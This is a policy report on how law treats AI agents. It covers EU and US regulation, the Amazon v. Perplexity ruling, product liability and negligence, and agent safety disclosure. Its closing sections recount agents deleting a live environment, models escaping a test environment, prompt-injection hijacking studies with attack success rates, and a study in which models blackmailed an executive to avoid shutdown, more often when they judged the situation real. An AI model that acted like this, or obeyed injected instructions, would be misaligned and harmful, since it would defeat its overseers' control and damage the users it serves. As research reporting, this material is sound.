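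The scope of this rule is unclear. CIOtrends reports two doubts raised by the law firm Bristows. First, a commission that a shop pays only after a sale may not count as payment for *proposing* the contract, in which case many commission-funded agents could avoid the rule. Second, a retailer's own assistant may always have a conflict of interest when it suggests the retailer's products. William Fry observes that such an assistant could then never buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking.

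A breach of Article 26 would automatically be an unfair commercial practice. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this makes it easier to prove than most unfair practices, for which an authority must generally show that the trader fell short of professional diligence and that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour. Consumers, consumer organisations and competitors could bring claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In widespread cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

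The proposal would not help a business whose invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, because it protects only consumers. Article 26 also excludes financial services. Even for shopping, the proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so the rules on who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction could differ across the 27 member states. William Fry adds that the ban on manipulative interfaces does not address merchants who manipulate the agent itself, for example with instructions hidden on a product page.

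The proposal also gives outside agents no right to enter a merchant's site. A US discussion draft, the AI AGENT Act, would give them a right to access online platforms with at least 50 million American customers. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the draft would also make agents owe legal duties of loyalty to the consumers they serve.

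### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up, was about whether a merchant can keep agents out under existing American law. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out of its store. It also objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an agent. Identification would have allowed Amazon to block it.

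Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she considered the user's permission insufficient because Amazon had refused permission.

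The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Under the statute, accessing a computer means entering it. Only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant. The Assistant could not have accessed Amazon's computers either, because the statute applies to persons and the court considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced.

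Smith also relied on the statute's criminal penalties, because courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct had been illegal access, a shopper who used the Assistant might also have committed a crime by helping. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The court limited the ruling to the facts before it and did not decide whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access. An agent that browses from its developer's own servers might raise that question, since those servers would contact the shop directly. Amazon can also still restrict agents through its terms of service with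 customers.

The court expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm. Its decision is therefore little help to someone whose agent buys the wrong goods or deletes a file. It does suggest that if an agent strays into a system closed to its user, the user may face a claim under the hacking statute. The user could reply that the access was not intentional, and no appeals court has yet decided such a case.

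### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

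A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to learn after sale, as well as relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later if the cause is an update, or a missing security update, within its control. These rules suit agents better than a test that considers only the product's condition on the day of sale.

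The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. This second ground will be of limited help to people harmed by ordinary office agents, because fewer such requirements apply to those agents than to high-risk systems.

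A more serious limit is the kinds of damage the directive covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A family may therefore have a claim if a home agent deletes its photographs, but a company has none under the directive if the same agent deletes its customer records. The directive also does not cover money that an agent sends to the wrong supplier.

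The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a scaffold is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the scaffold into a paid agent is liable for defects in the finished product, including those that came from the scaffold.

Courts will still have to decide when an agent's mistake amounts to a defect. People are not entitled to expect perfect safety from any product, so one bad action in 10,000 may not make an agent defective. Manufacturers may also be able to argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

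### Negligence and unintended acts

Negligence law can apply to a business that uses an agent as well as to the firm that built it, whatever kind of product the agent is. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and so caused a loss. An agent is not a legal person, so courts look at the people and companies behind it. They may ask, for example, whether a business tested the agent, limited its permissions and supervised its work.

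Lack of intent is no defence to a negligence claim over an agent's act, because negligence law exists largely for unintended harm. Liability usually depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, so a business that lets an agent read emails from strangers and make payments without a limit would find it hard to argue that the resulting fraud was unforeseeable. The business would have a better defence if the agent caused harm in a way that no developer or researcher had seen before, and the injured person might then recover nothing.

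*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how the principle works for a simple chatbot. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to decide because one company ran the website and the passenger had a record of what the chatbot wrote.

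Purely financial losses are often harder to recover. In negligence cases, courts in England and much of the United States generally refuse to compensate them unless the parties had a special relationship, such as one in which the defendant took responsibility for advice. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier may therefore have to rely on its contract with the agent's builder, and software contracts commonly cap the builder's liability.

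### Timing, proof and money

The rules differ most in what someone must prove and whether they can do so before harm occurs.

| Rule | Who must act | When it applies | What a regulator or claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Provider and deployer | Since February 2025 | Serious distortion of behaviour, with actual or likely significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (contact with people) | Provider | Since August 2026 | Missing or inadequate disclosure |
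| UK data protection law | Mainly the controller | Whenever the agent handles personal data | Failure to comply; the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Trader offering the agent to consumers | Proposal only | Breach of the article |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer of the product or of a defective component | After damage, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Defect, damage and a causal link |
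| Negligence | Anyone who owes a duty of care | After loss | Lack of reasonable care, a causal link and loss |

The case for relying on liability is that a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent beforehand, and no regulator has to predict which uses will turn out to be dangerous. The risk of losing customers gives the company another reason. In another survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake, although people may be more forgiving in practice.

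This incentive is weak for a company with little money. Suppose a start-up with €50,000 in assets could spend €20,000 on testing to remove a 2% chance that its agent causes €5 million in losses. The testing would prevent an expected loss of €100,000, so it is worth the cost. But the start-up cannot lose more than the €50,000 it owns, so its own expected loss is only €1,000, and on financial grounds alone it would skip the testing. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Small firms below the revenue thresholds of the frontier laws are the most likely to be judgment-proof.

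The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this problem by allowing, but not requiring, member states to use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent. A public scheme would compensate the victim without giving the start-up any more reason to test.

### When several parties control the outcome

Establishing who caused the harm can be hard even when a defendant is solvent. Suppose an Irish joinery firm uses an agent that a start-up built on an open-weight model. A fraudster emails the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions, and the agent pays €60,000 into the fraudster's account. The fraudster is plainly liable but has disappeared.

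Each of the remaining parties controlled part of the outcome, and each can blame the others with some justification. The model's developer trained a model that follows instructions hidden in a document, but it can argue that the start-up should have filtered the agent's input. The start-up did not filter it, but can argue that the joinery gave the agent unlimited access to its bank account. The joinery can argue that it bought the agent to pay invoices and had no means of testing the model.

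The joinery cannot use the Product Liability Directive because it is a business and its loss is financial. A negligence claim would also be difficult because the loss is financial. The joinery's contract is with the start-up, which may have capped its own liability at a year's subscription fees. Its only contract with the model's developer, if any, is an open-weight licence that disclaims responsibility. The law firm Steptoe attributes such difficulties to liability rules designed for clearly defined roles, while an agent's behaviour may depend on its developer, provider, deployer and user at once.

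If the agent had injured an individual, the directive would have made shared responsibility easier to handle. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Similarly, under Article 36 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a trader held liable for an unfair online practice could recover money from business partners that contributed to it, including software suppliers.

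Regulators often look first to the organisation that chose to use the agent. The UK joint statement does this, and under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, a business can count as the deployer even if it has no technical control over the system. This gives the public someone to complain to, but the business can pass the cost on to its suppliers only if its contracts allow it.

Records of the agent's actions would help any of these parties prove its case. The four UK regulators found in a recent report on AI and consumers that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved, and some respondents wanted traceable logs, as Lewis Silkin reports. Legal 500's article on Muse recommends that contracts specify which actions an agent may take, which changes need approval and which records each party can see. A bank can negotiate such terms with its supplier, but a joinery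 buying a standard subscription will usually have to accept the supplier's terms.

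## Which safety duties are missing for agents below the thresholds

Liability gives a firm a reason to test its agent but does not require any particular test. Frontier laws require assessments, safety plans and incident reports, but only from companies that train the largest models.

Suppose a firm with ten employees and $5 million in annual revenue sells an office agent to 200,000 users in the EU, California and Illinois. The agent reads and sends mail, pays bills and runs code. It uses an open-weight model that another company trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 4% of the American one. Because the firm has not trained a model, it would have no frontier duties even if its revenue grew a thousandfold. Everything it publishes clearly excludes hiring, lending and the other high-risk uses, which should keep the agent outside the EU's high-risk category.

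The firm still has legal duties. In the EU, it must design the agent so that a supplier who receives its email can tell that an AI system wrote it and on whose behalf. It must not sell an agent that manipulates people and causes them significant harm. It must protect the personal data it handles, and it may have to pay for damage the agent causes.

### The duties compared

The table compares the firm's position with that of a large developer whose model meets the coverage tests. The EU entries are based on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their binding duties under the AI Act.

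| Duty | Large developer of a covered model | Builder of the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assess dangerous abilities and loss of control before release | EU: must examine four set risks. California and Illinois: must follow its own published method | None |
| Publish a safety framework | California: now. Illinois: from 2028. EU: must write one and give it to the AI Office | None |
| Secure the model | EU: must protect it against theft. California and Illinois: framework must cover unreleased parameters | None for the model, whose parameters are public; must secure personal data |
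| Submit to outside audit | Illinois: yearly from 2028. EU: outside evaluators normally take part in testing. California: none | None |
| Report serious incidents | California: within 15 days. Illinois: within 72 hours. EU: to the AI Office | None under the AI Act for this agent; other laws cover some data breaches and security flaws |
| Protect whistleblowers | California and Illinois: special protection for safety staff | General whistleblower law |
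| Inform firms that build on the model | EU: must supply documentation. California and Illinois: must publish a report on each new model | Supplies no model, and may receive no documentation itself |

The first row matters most. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a provider following the Code must assess whether its model could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or escape human control. The provider must test the model with tools and a scaffold attached, because a model may do things as an agent that it never does when answering single questions. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for uncertainty, and must restrict or withhold the model if the risk is too high.

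The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a large frontier developer choose its own tests and pass marks but requires it to publish a summary of the results when it releases a model.

The office agent's builder could skip all testing and connect the agent to 200,000 mailboxes and payment accounts without checking what happens when an email contains hidden instructions. A full assessment of weapons risks would probably be excessive for this firm, since more capable models are already public. But no frontier law substitutes a simpler assessment suited to an agent that spends money.

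The lack of a security duty matters less than it appears to in the table, because the state laws cover theft or alteration of a model before release, and anyone can already download the model the firm uses. The firm's main security problem is unauthorised use of its customers' accounts, which the frontier laws do not address.

### Audits and incident reports

Illinois has the strictest audit rule. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes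 that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

An Illinois audit is narrower than a safety test. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. An auditor would have nothing to examine at a ten-person firm with no framework.

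The incident rules would also not cover most accidents with office agents, even if they applied to the firm. In both states, a "critical safety incident" means a death or injury after someone steals the model or its developer loses control of it, harm on a catastrophic scale, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent paying €60,000 to a fraudster fits none of these categories. Under both laws, frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report such incidents involving their smaller models, but this does not apply to the office agent's builder, which is not a frontier developer.

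Data protection law covers part of the difference in Europe. If the agent emails a payroll file to a stranger, the customer must usually notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and a builder that processes data for the customer must tell the customer promptly. If customers install the builder's software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also require the builder to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Neither law requires a report when the agent pays the same bill twice. A hundred customers could each lose money this way and treat it as an isolated mistake, and no authority would learn that the losses shared a cause.

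### Whistleblowers and firms downstream

California and Illinois protect employees who handle safety incidents at frontier developers, including developers below the revenue threshold. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Unlike California's other frontier duties, its whistleblower protection covers reports of catastrophic danger from any of the developer's foundation models, not just those above 10^26 FLOP.

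An engineer at the office-agent firm has to rely on general law, which in California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But if the engineer finds that a simple trick makes the agent pay strangers, it may be hard to identify a breach, because no rule required the firm to test for the trick. The lack of a testing duty therefore weakens protection for employees who might reveal that the firm didn't test.

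The firm also has a weak claim to information from the model's developer. The AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' abilities and limits. It waives this duty for models below the systemic-risk category if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, architecture and usage information. The firm may therefore not know how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document such as an invoice, even if it knows the model's architecture.

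### If the base model is a covered one

If the firm rents access to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP from a developer with several billion dollars in revenue, all the duties in the table's middle column apply to that developer. The firm receives documentation under EU law, and the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer.

The firm's own duties barely change. It still does not have to test the agent it sells, set a limit on payments or publish a framework. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular agent, with its own tools and settings. A payment limit has to be built into the agent, but some protections work best in the model, such as preventing it from repeating sensitive training data, because otherwise every downstream firm would have to build the same safeguard.

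It is also unclear how far the developer's assessment must extend. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office to explain what providers must do about "foreseeable" uses of their models in agents. A developer can foresee in general that agents will handle payments and mail, but it can hardly test every combination its customers might build.

### If a customer uses the agent for hiring

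In a second variation, the firm keeps its original model, but a customer instructs the agent to rank job applicants. From December 2027, EU law will treat that customer as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, is meant to help a customer in this position. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its product for a high-risk use. The office-agent firm has done this to stay out of the high-risk category. The customer therefore has the full set of duties, and the firm doesn't have to help it comply.

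The customer ignored a clear restriction, though many customers will never have read it. These high-risk duties do not apply to the customer until December 2027, but discrimination and data protection law already do.

The change also adds no frontier duties. A recruitment agent must be accurate enough for its purpose, but neither the customer nor the firm has to assess loss of control the way a systemic-risk provider must.

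### If a user runs it at home

In the last variation, someone installs the agent and its model on a home computer to sort family mail and pay household bills. The firm is still the provider, so it keeps its duties on disclosure and manipulation. The user has no deployer's duties, because the AI Act excludes purely personal use. EU data protection law also excludes such use, and the firm may not be handling any data if it all stays on the home computer.

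The firm also can no longer see what the agent does, such as making a strange payment, or switch off one user's copy, unless it has built in a way to do so. The family, however, can use the EU's new product liability rules, which would not help an office with its business losses.

If the user instead builds an agent from a downloaded model and a volunteer's free scaffold, there may be no seller to sue or supervise. The user is then the only obvious person to carry out any of the duties in the table.

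### What agent developers disclose

Firms may test their agents and publish the results even without a duty to do so. The best evidence on whether they do is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, for which Staufer and colleagues selected 12 chat products, 13 business platforms and 5 browser agents from 95 candidates. Each product had to meet the criteria for autonomy, be publicly available, be usable without software engineering, and be suited to general tasks. It also needed either substantial public interest or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry safety groups.

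The researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent, or 1,350 in all, as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and a second researcher checked every entry. They did not test the agents. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry. While 23% replied, only four companies gave substantive comments.

The record was weakest on safety. The researchers looked for eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items across all agents.

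| Type of agent | Safety items with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only five of the 30 agents had published internal safety test results, and the researchers found documented outside testing for three. Four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train frontier models. Nine developers published scores for how well their agents performed tasks, but those agents often had no published safety results.

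Business platforms mostly presented safety as data security and compliance certification. HubSpot, for instance, reported that an outside company had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gave no method or results. Such a test can reveal a weak password system without showing whether an agent will pay a false invoice.

These figures measure disclosure, not testing. Staufer and colleagues distinguish between finding no information about a safeguard and confirming that it does not exist, and some companies that published nothing may test thoroughly in private. The survey also predates most of the laws discussed here. California's SB 53, for example, took effect the day after the cut-off. Finally, the survey covers only prominent products. The ten-person firm might qualify through its search traffic, but thousands of less visible builders would not, and there is little reason to expect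 them to publish more.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance, with ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different selection rules, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved. But they suggest that publicity and competition have not been enough to make safety reporting routine.

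### Is there a gap?

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, partly because of how it measures performance. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense for software that reads X-rays, because doctors can check its answers. But an agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance speed, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to check its decisions against.

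Human oversight raises a similar difficulty. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely, but stopping the office agent after it has emailed a confidential file does not undo the disclosure, and an agent halfway through a set of payments may have no safe state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that useful control depends more on automatic logs and detecting unusual behaviour than on a person watching a screen.

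They also find that only model providers must address deliberate misuse, while those who build high-risk agents have general cybersecurity duties. The Act lists mostly older attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data. The general duty to resist attacks probably covers prompt injection too, but providers have no specific standard to follow.

Most of this criticism concerns agents regulated much more heavily than the office agent. The detailed analysis in *Regulating AI Agents* assumes an agent that is both high-risk and built on a systemic-risk model. If the Act works poorly for that agent, the office agent's position is worse, because neither set of duties applies to it. Gardhouse and Oueslati propose technical standards for high-risk agents and guidance for providers of systemic-risk models, but neither would bind the ten-person firm.

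The opposing view is that regulators already have the powers they need. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson, asked in September 2026 about calls for new safeguards, said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more money, expertise and political support. Both were talking about advanced models, so their comments do not settle the question for smaller agents.

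The argument for ordinary agents is stronger when it rests on the general laws on data, consumers and liability. The office agent could pay a bill twice, leak a payroll file, send money to a fraudster, or help a dishonest user break into another company's network. Contract law may cover the double payment, data protection law the leak, and criminal law the people behind the fraud and the break-in. Existing law thus reaches all four in some form, although the victim may recover nothing.

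Of those laws, however, only data protection clearly requires the firm to take precautions before anything happens, and only for personal data. Enforcing the other laws perfectly would lead to more punishment or compensation, but it would not create a duty to test the agent's payments before release. The law therefore lacks some preventive duties, even if it already recognises most of the harms.

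California left this gap deliberately. In SB 53, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. Lawmakers may reasonably decide not to require a ten-person firm to prepare for catastrophes, but whether a product with access to 200,000 people's money should need a basic test is a separate question.

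### Duties without enforcement

Some problems come from weak enforcement, and these affect the largest developers too. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Those staff have to understand the world's most advanced models and will have little time for a model at 40% of the threshold.

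In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the AI Act required. That duty was already in force, so another law would not have helped.

The Commission has since sent its first formal requests for information, asking providers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. Experts disagree about whether that power extends to a model still in testing, since the Act is a product law and such a model may never have been on sale. The Commission says a provider's duties begin with the main training run. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also sees a practical weakness, because a company can say it has shut down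 the model and is using another.

National market surveillance authorities would supervise the office agent because one company made the model and another made the agent. The AI Office would be responsible for the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay action against agents. If the office agent concealed that it was an AI system, a national authority could act without any new law, but it would need enough staff to detect the concealment.

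California's SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers some duties, including incident reporting, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. The Illinois law has the same limit. A frontier developer with $80 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the Attorney General would need another legal basis to fine it. Employees in California can still sue such a developer if it retaliates against them.

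The penalties are modest even for large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Illinois allows $3 million for a repeat violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU maximum for the same company would be €15 million.

More staff and higher fines would address these failures and make some existing duties for the office agent more effective, especially those on disclosure and personal data. But the agent's builder would still have no legal duty to test how it handles payments, report repeated errors or give customers its test results.

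## How a single agent below the thresholds can behave unsafely

The ten-person firm described above could sell its office agent without testing how it handles payments. A useful test would have to cover at least four kinds of failure. The agent might make an ordinary mistake that its permissions turn into serious damage. It might follow instructions that a stranger hid in an email. It might pursue a reasonable goal by means its user would reject. Or it might run on a model that lost part of its safety training during fine-tuning. Frontier models can fail in all four ways too, and much of the evidence comes from them because researchers and journalists examine them most often.

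### Mistakes with broad permissions

In the simplest case, someone gives an agent more access than its task needs, often because narrower permissions take time to set up. The agent then makes a mistake, such as treating a live database as a test copy. If neither the software nor a person blocks the action, it takes effect at once. How much damage it does depends mainly on what the agent was able to change.

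Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The agent sold goods at a loss and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. The losses were trivial because the confused agent controlled only the shop.

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had much more access. In mid-December 2025, engineers at the company's cloud business, AWS, let Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to a repost of the newspaper's text, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same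 permissions as the engineers operating them. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. According to The Decoder, the company told the *Financial Times* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

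These versions of events differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon does not dispute that Kiro was involved, but it attributes the event to an account that had more permissions than it should have. Its remedy, mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, would limit an agent and a careless engineer equally. Gardhouse and Oueslati call the event a "regional outage", which overstates it if Amazon is right that only one service stopped.

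Rare mistakes add up when an agent takes many actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls, and mistakes are equally likely on reversible and irreversible actions, the agent will make an irreversible mistake about once every 125 days. Better models would lower the error rate, and a spending limit or a backup would reduce the damage whatever model the agent uses.

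### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection can succeed without any mistake by the user. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in a document. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions acts with all the permissions its user gave it, so the attacker doesn't need the user's password.

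Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to this misplaced trust. Chu classified the papers alone, so other researchers might have sorted some differently. The survey also covers attacks on an agent's memory, in which a document the agent reads today changes what it does weeks later in an unrelated task. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for such delayed attacks, so an agent could pass all of them and still be vulnerable.

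Researchers test agents against immediate attacks in simulated offices. In a typical scenario from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing instructions to do something harmful. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it carries them out.

In September 2025, CAISI published such a test of three models from DeepSeek. Agents running on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded models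 on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. An independent agent builder might well do the same.

This result concerns a model below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for the base model behind R1. By the rule of thumb, that run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The ratio of 12 does not show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The announcement was also openly political, quoting the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The finding is therefore worth checking against tests by others.

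One such test was a large public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The agents used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read. An attack counted only if the agent's final reply also met set conditions, which almost always included giving the user no sign of what had happened.

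People succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of hijacking an agent running on Opus 4.5, and about 8 for one running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a low success rate gives limited protection to an agent that reads many emails from strangers.

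The competition was usually easier for attackers than real life is. Participants saw the conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper limits for single-turn attacks. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. But a real attacker can adapt over several exchanges, which the rules did not allow.

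The open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models. They included Kimi K2, which is below the EU threshold, and SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. When the researchers reused 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none that had succeeded against the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the strongest model can therefore often be used against agents that run on weaker ones.

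A newer open model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with email, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of model, harmful task and type of document. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one harmful task and one type of document.

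GLM-5.2's training compute is unknown, but Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, far below the $500 million at which the heavier American duties begin. A company below the revenue threshold can therefore build a model that resists hijacking well. But no one required Z.ai to do so, and the company published no hijacking results of its own.

### Unacceptable means to an ordinary goal

An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it and it makes no mistake about the facts. A user gives it a goal without listing every method that is off limits. When the agent meets an obstacle, such as a refusal, a waiting list or a restriction on its access, it finds a workaround that nothing in its training or software stops it from using.

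The best-known laboratory test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and control of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

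R1's result shows that a model at about a third of the EU threshold can resort to blackmail as readily as larger ones. But the researchers built the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious move and few other options could work. An office agent will rarely find both a notice of its own replacement and an executive's secret. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. The test can also understate the risk, because models may behave better when they think they are being tested. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

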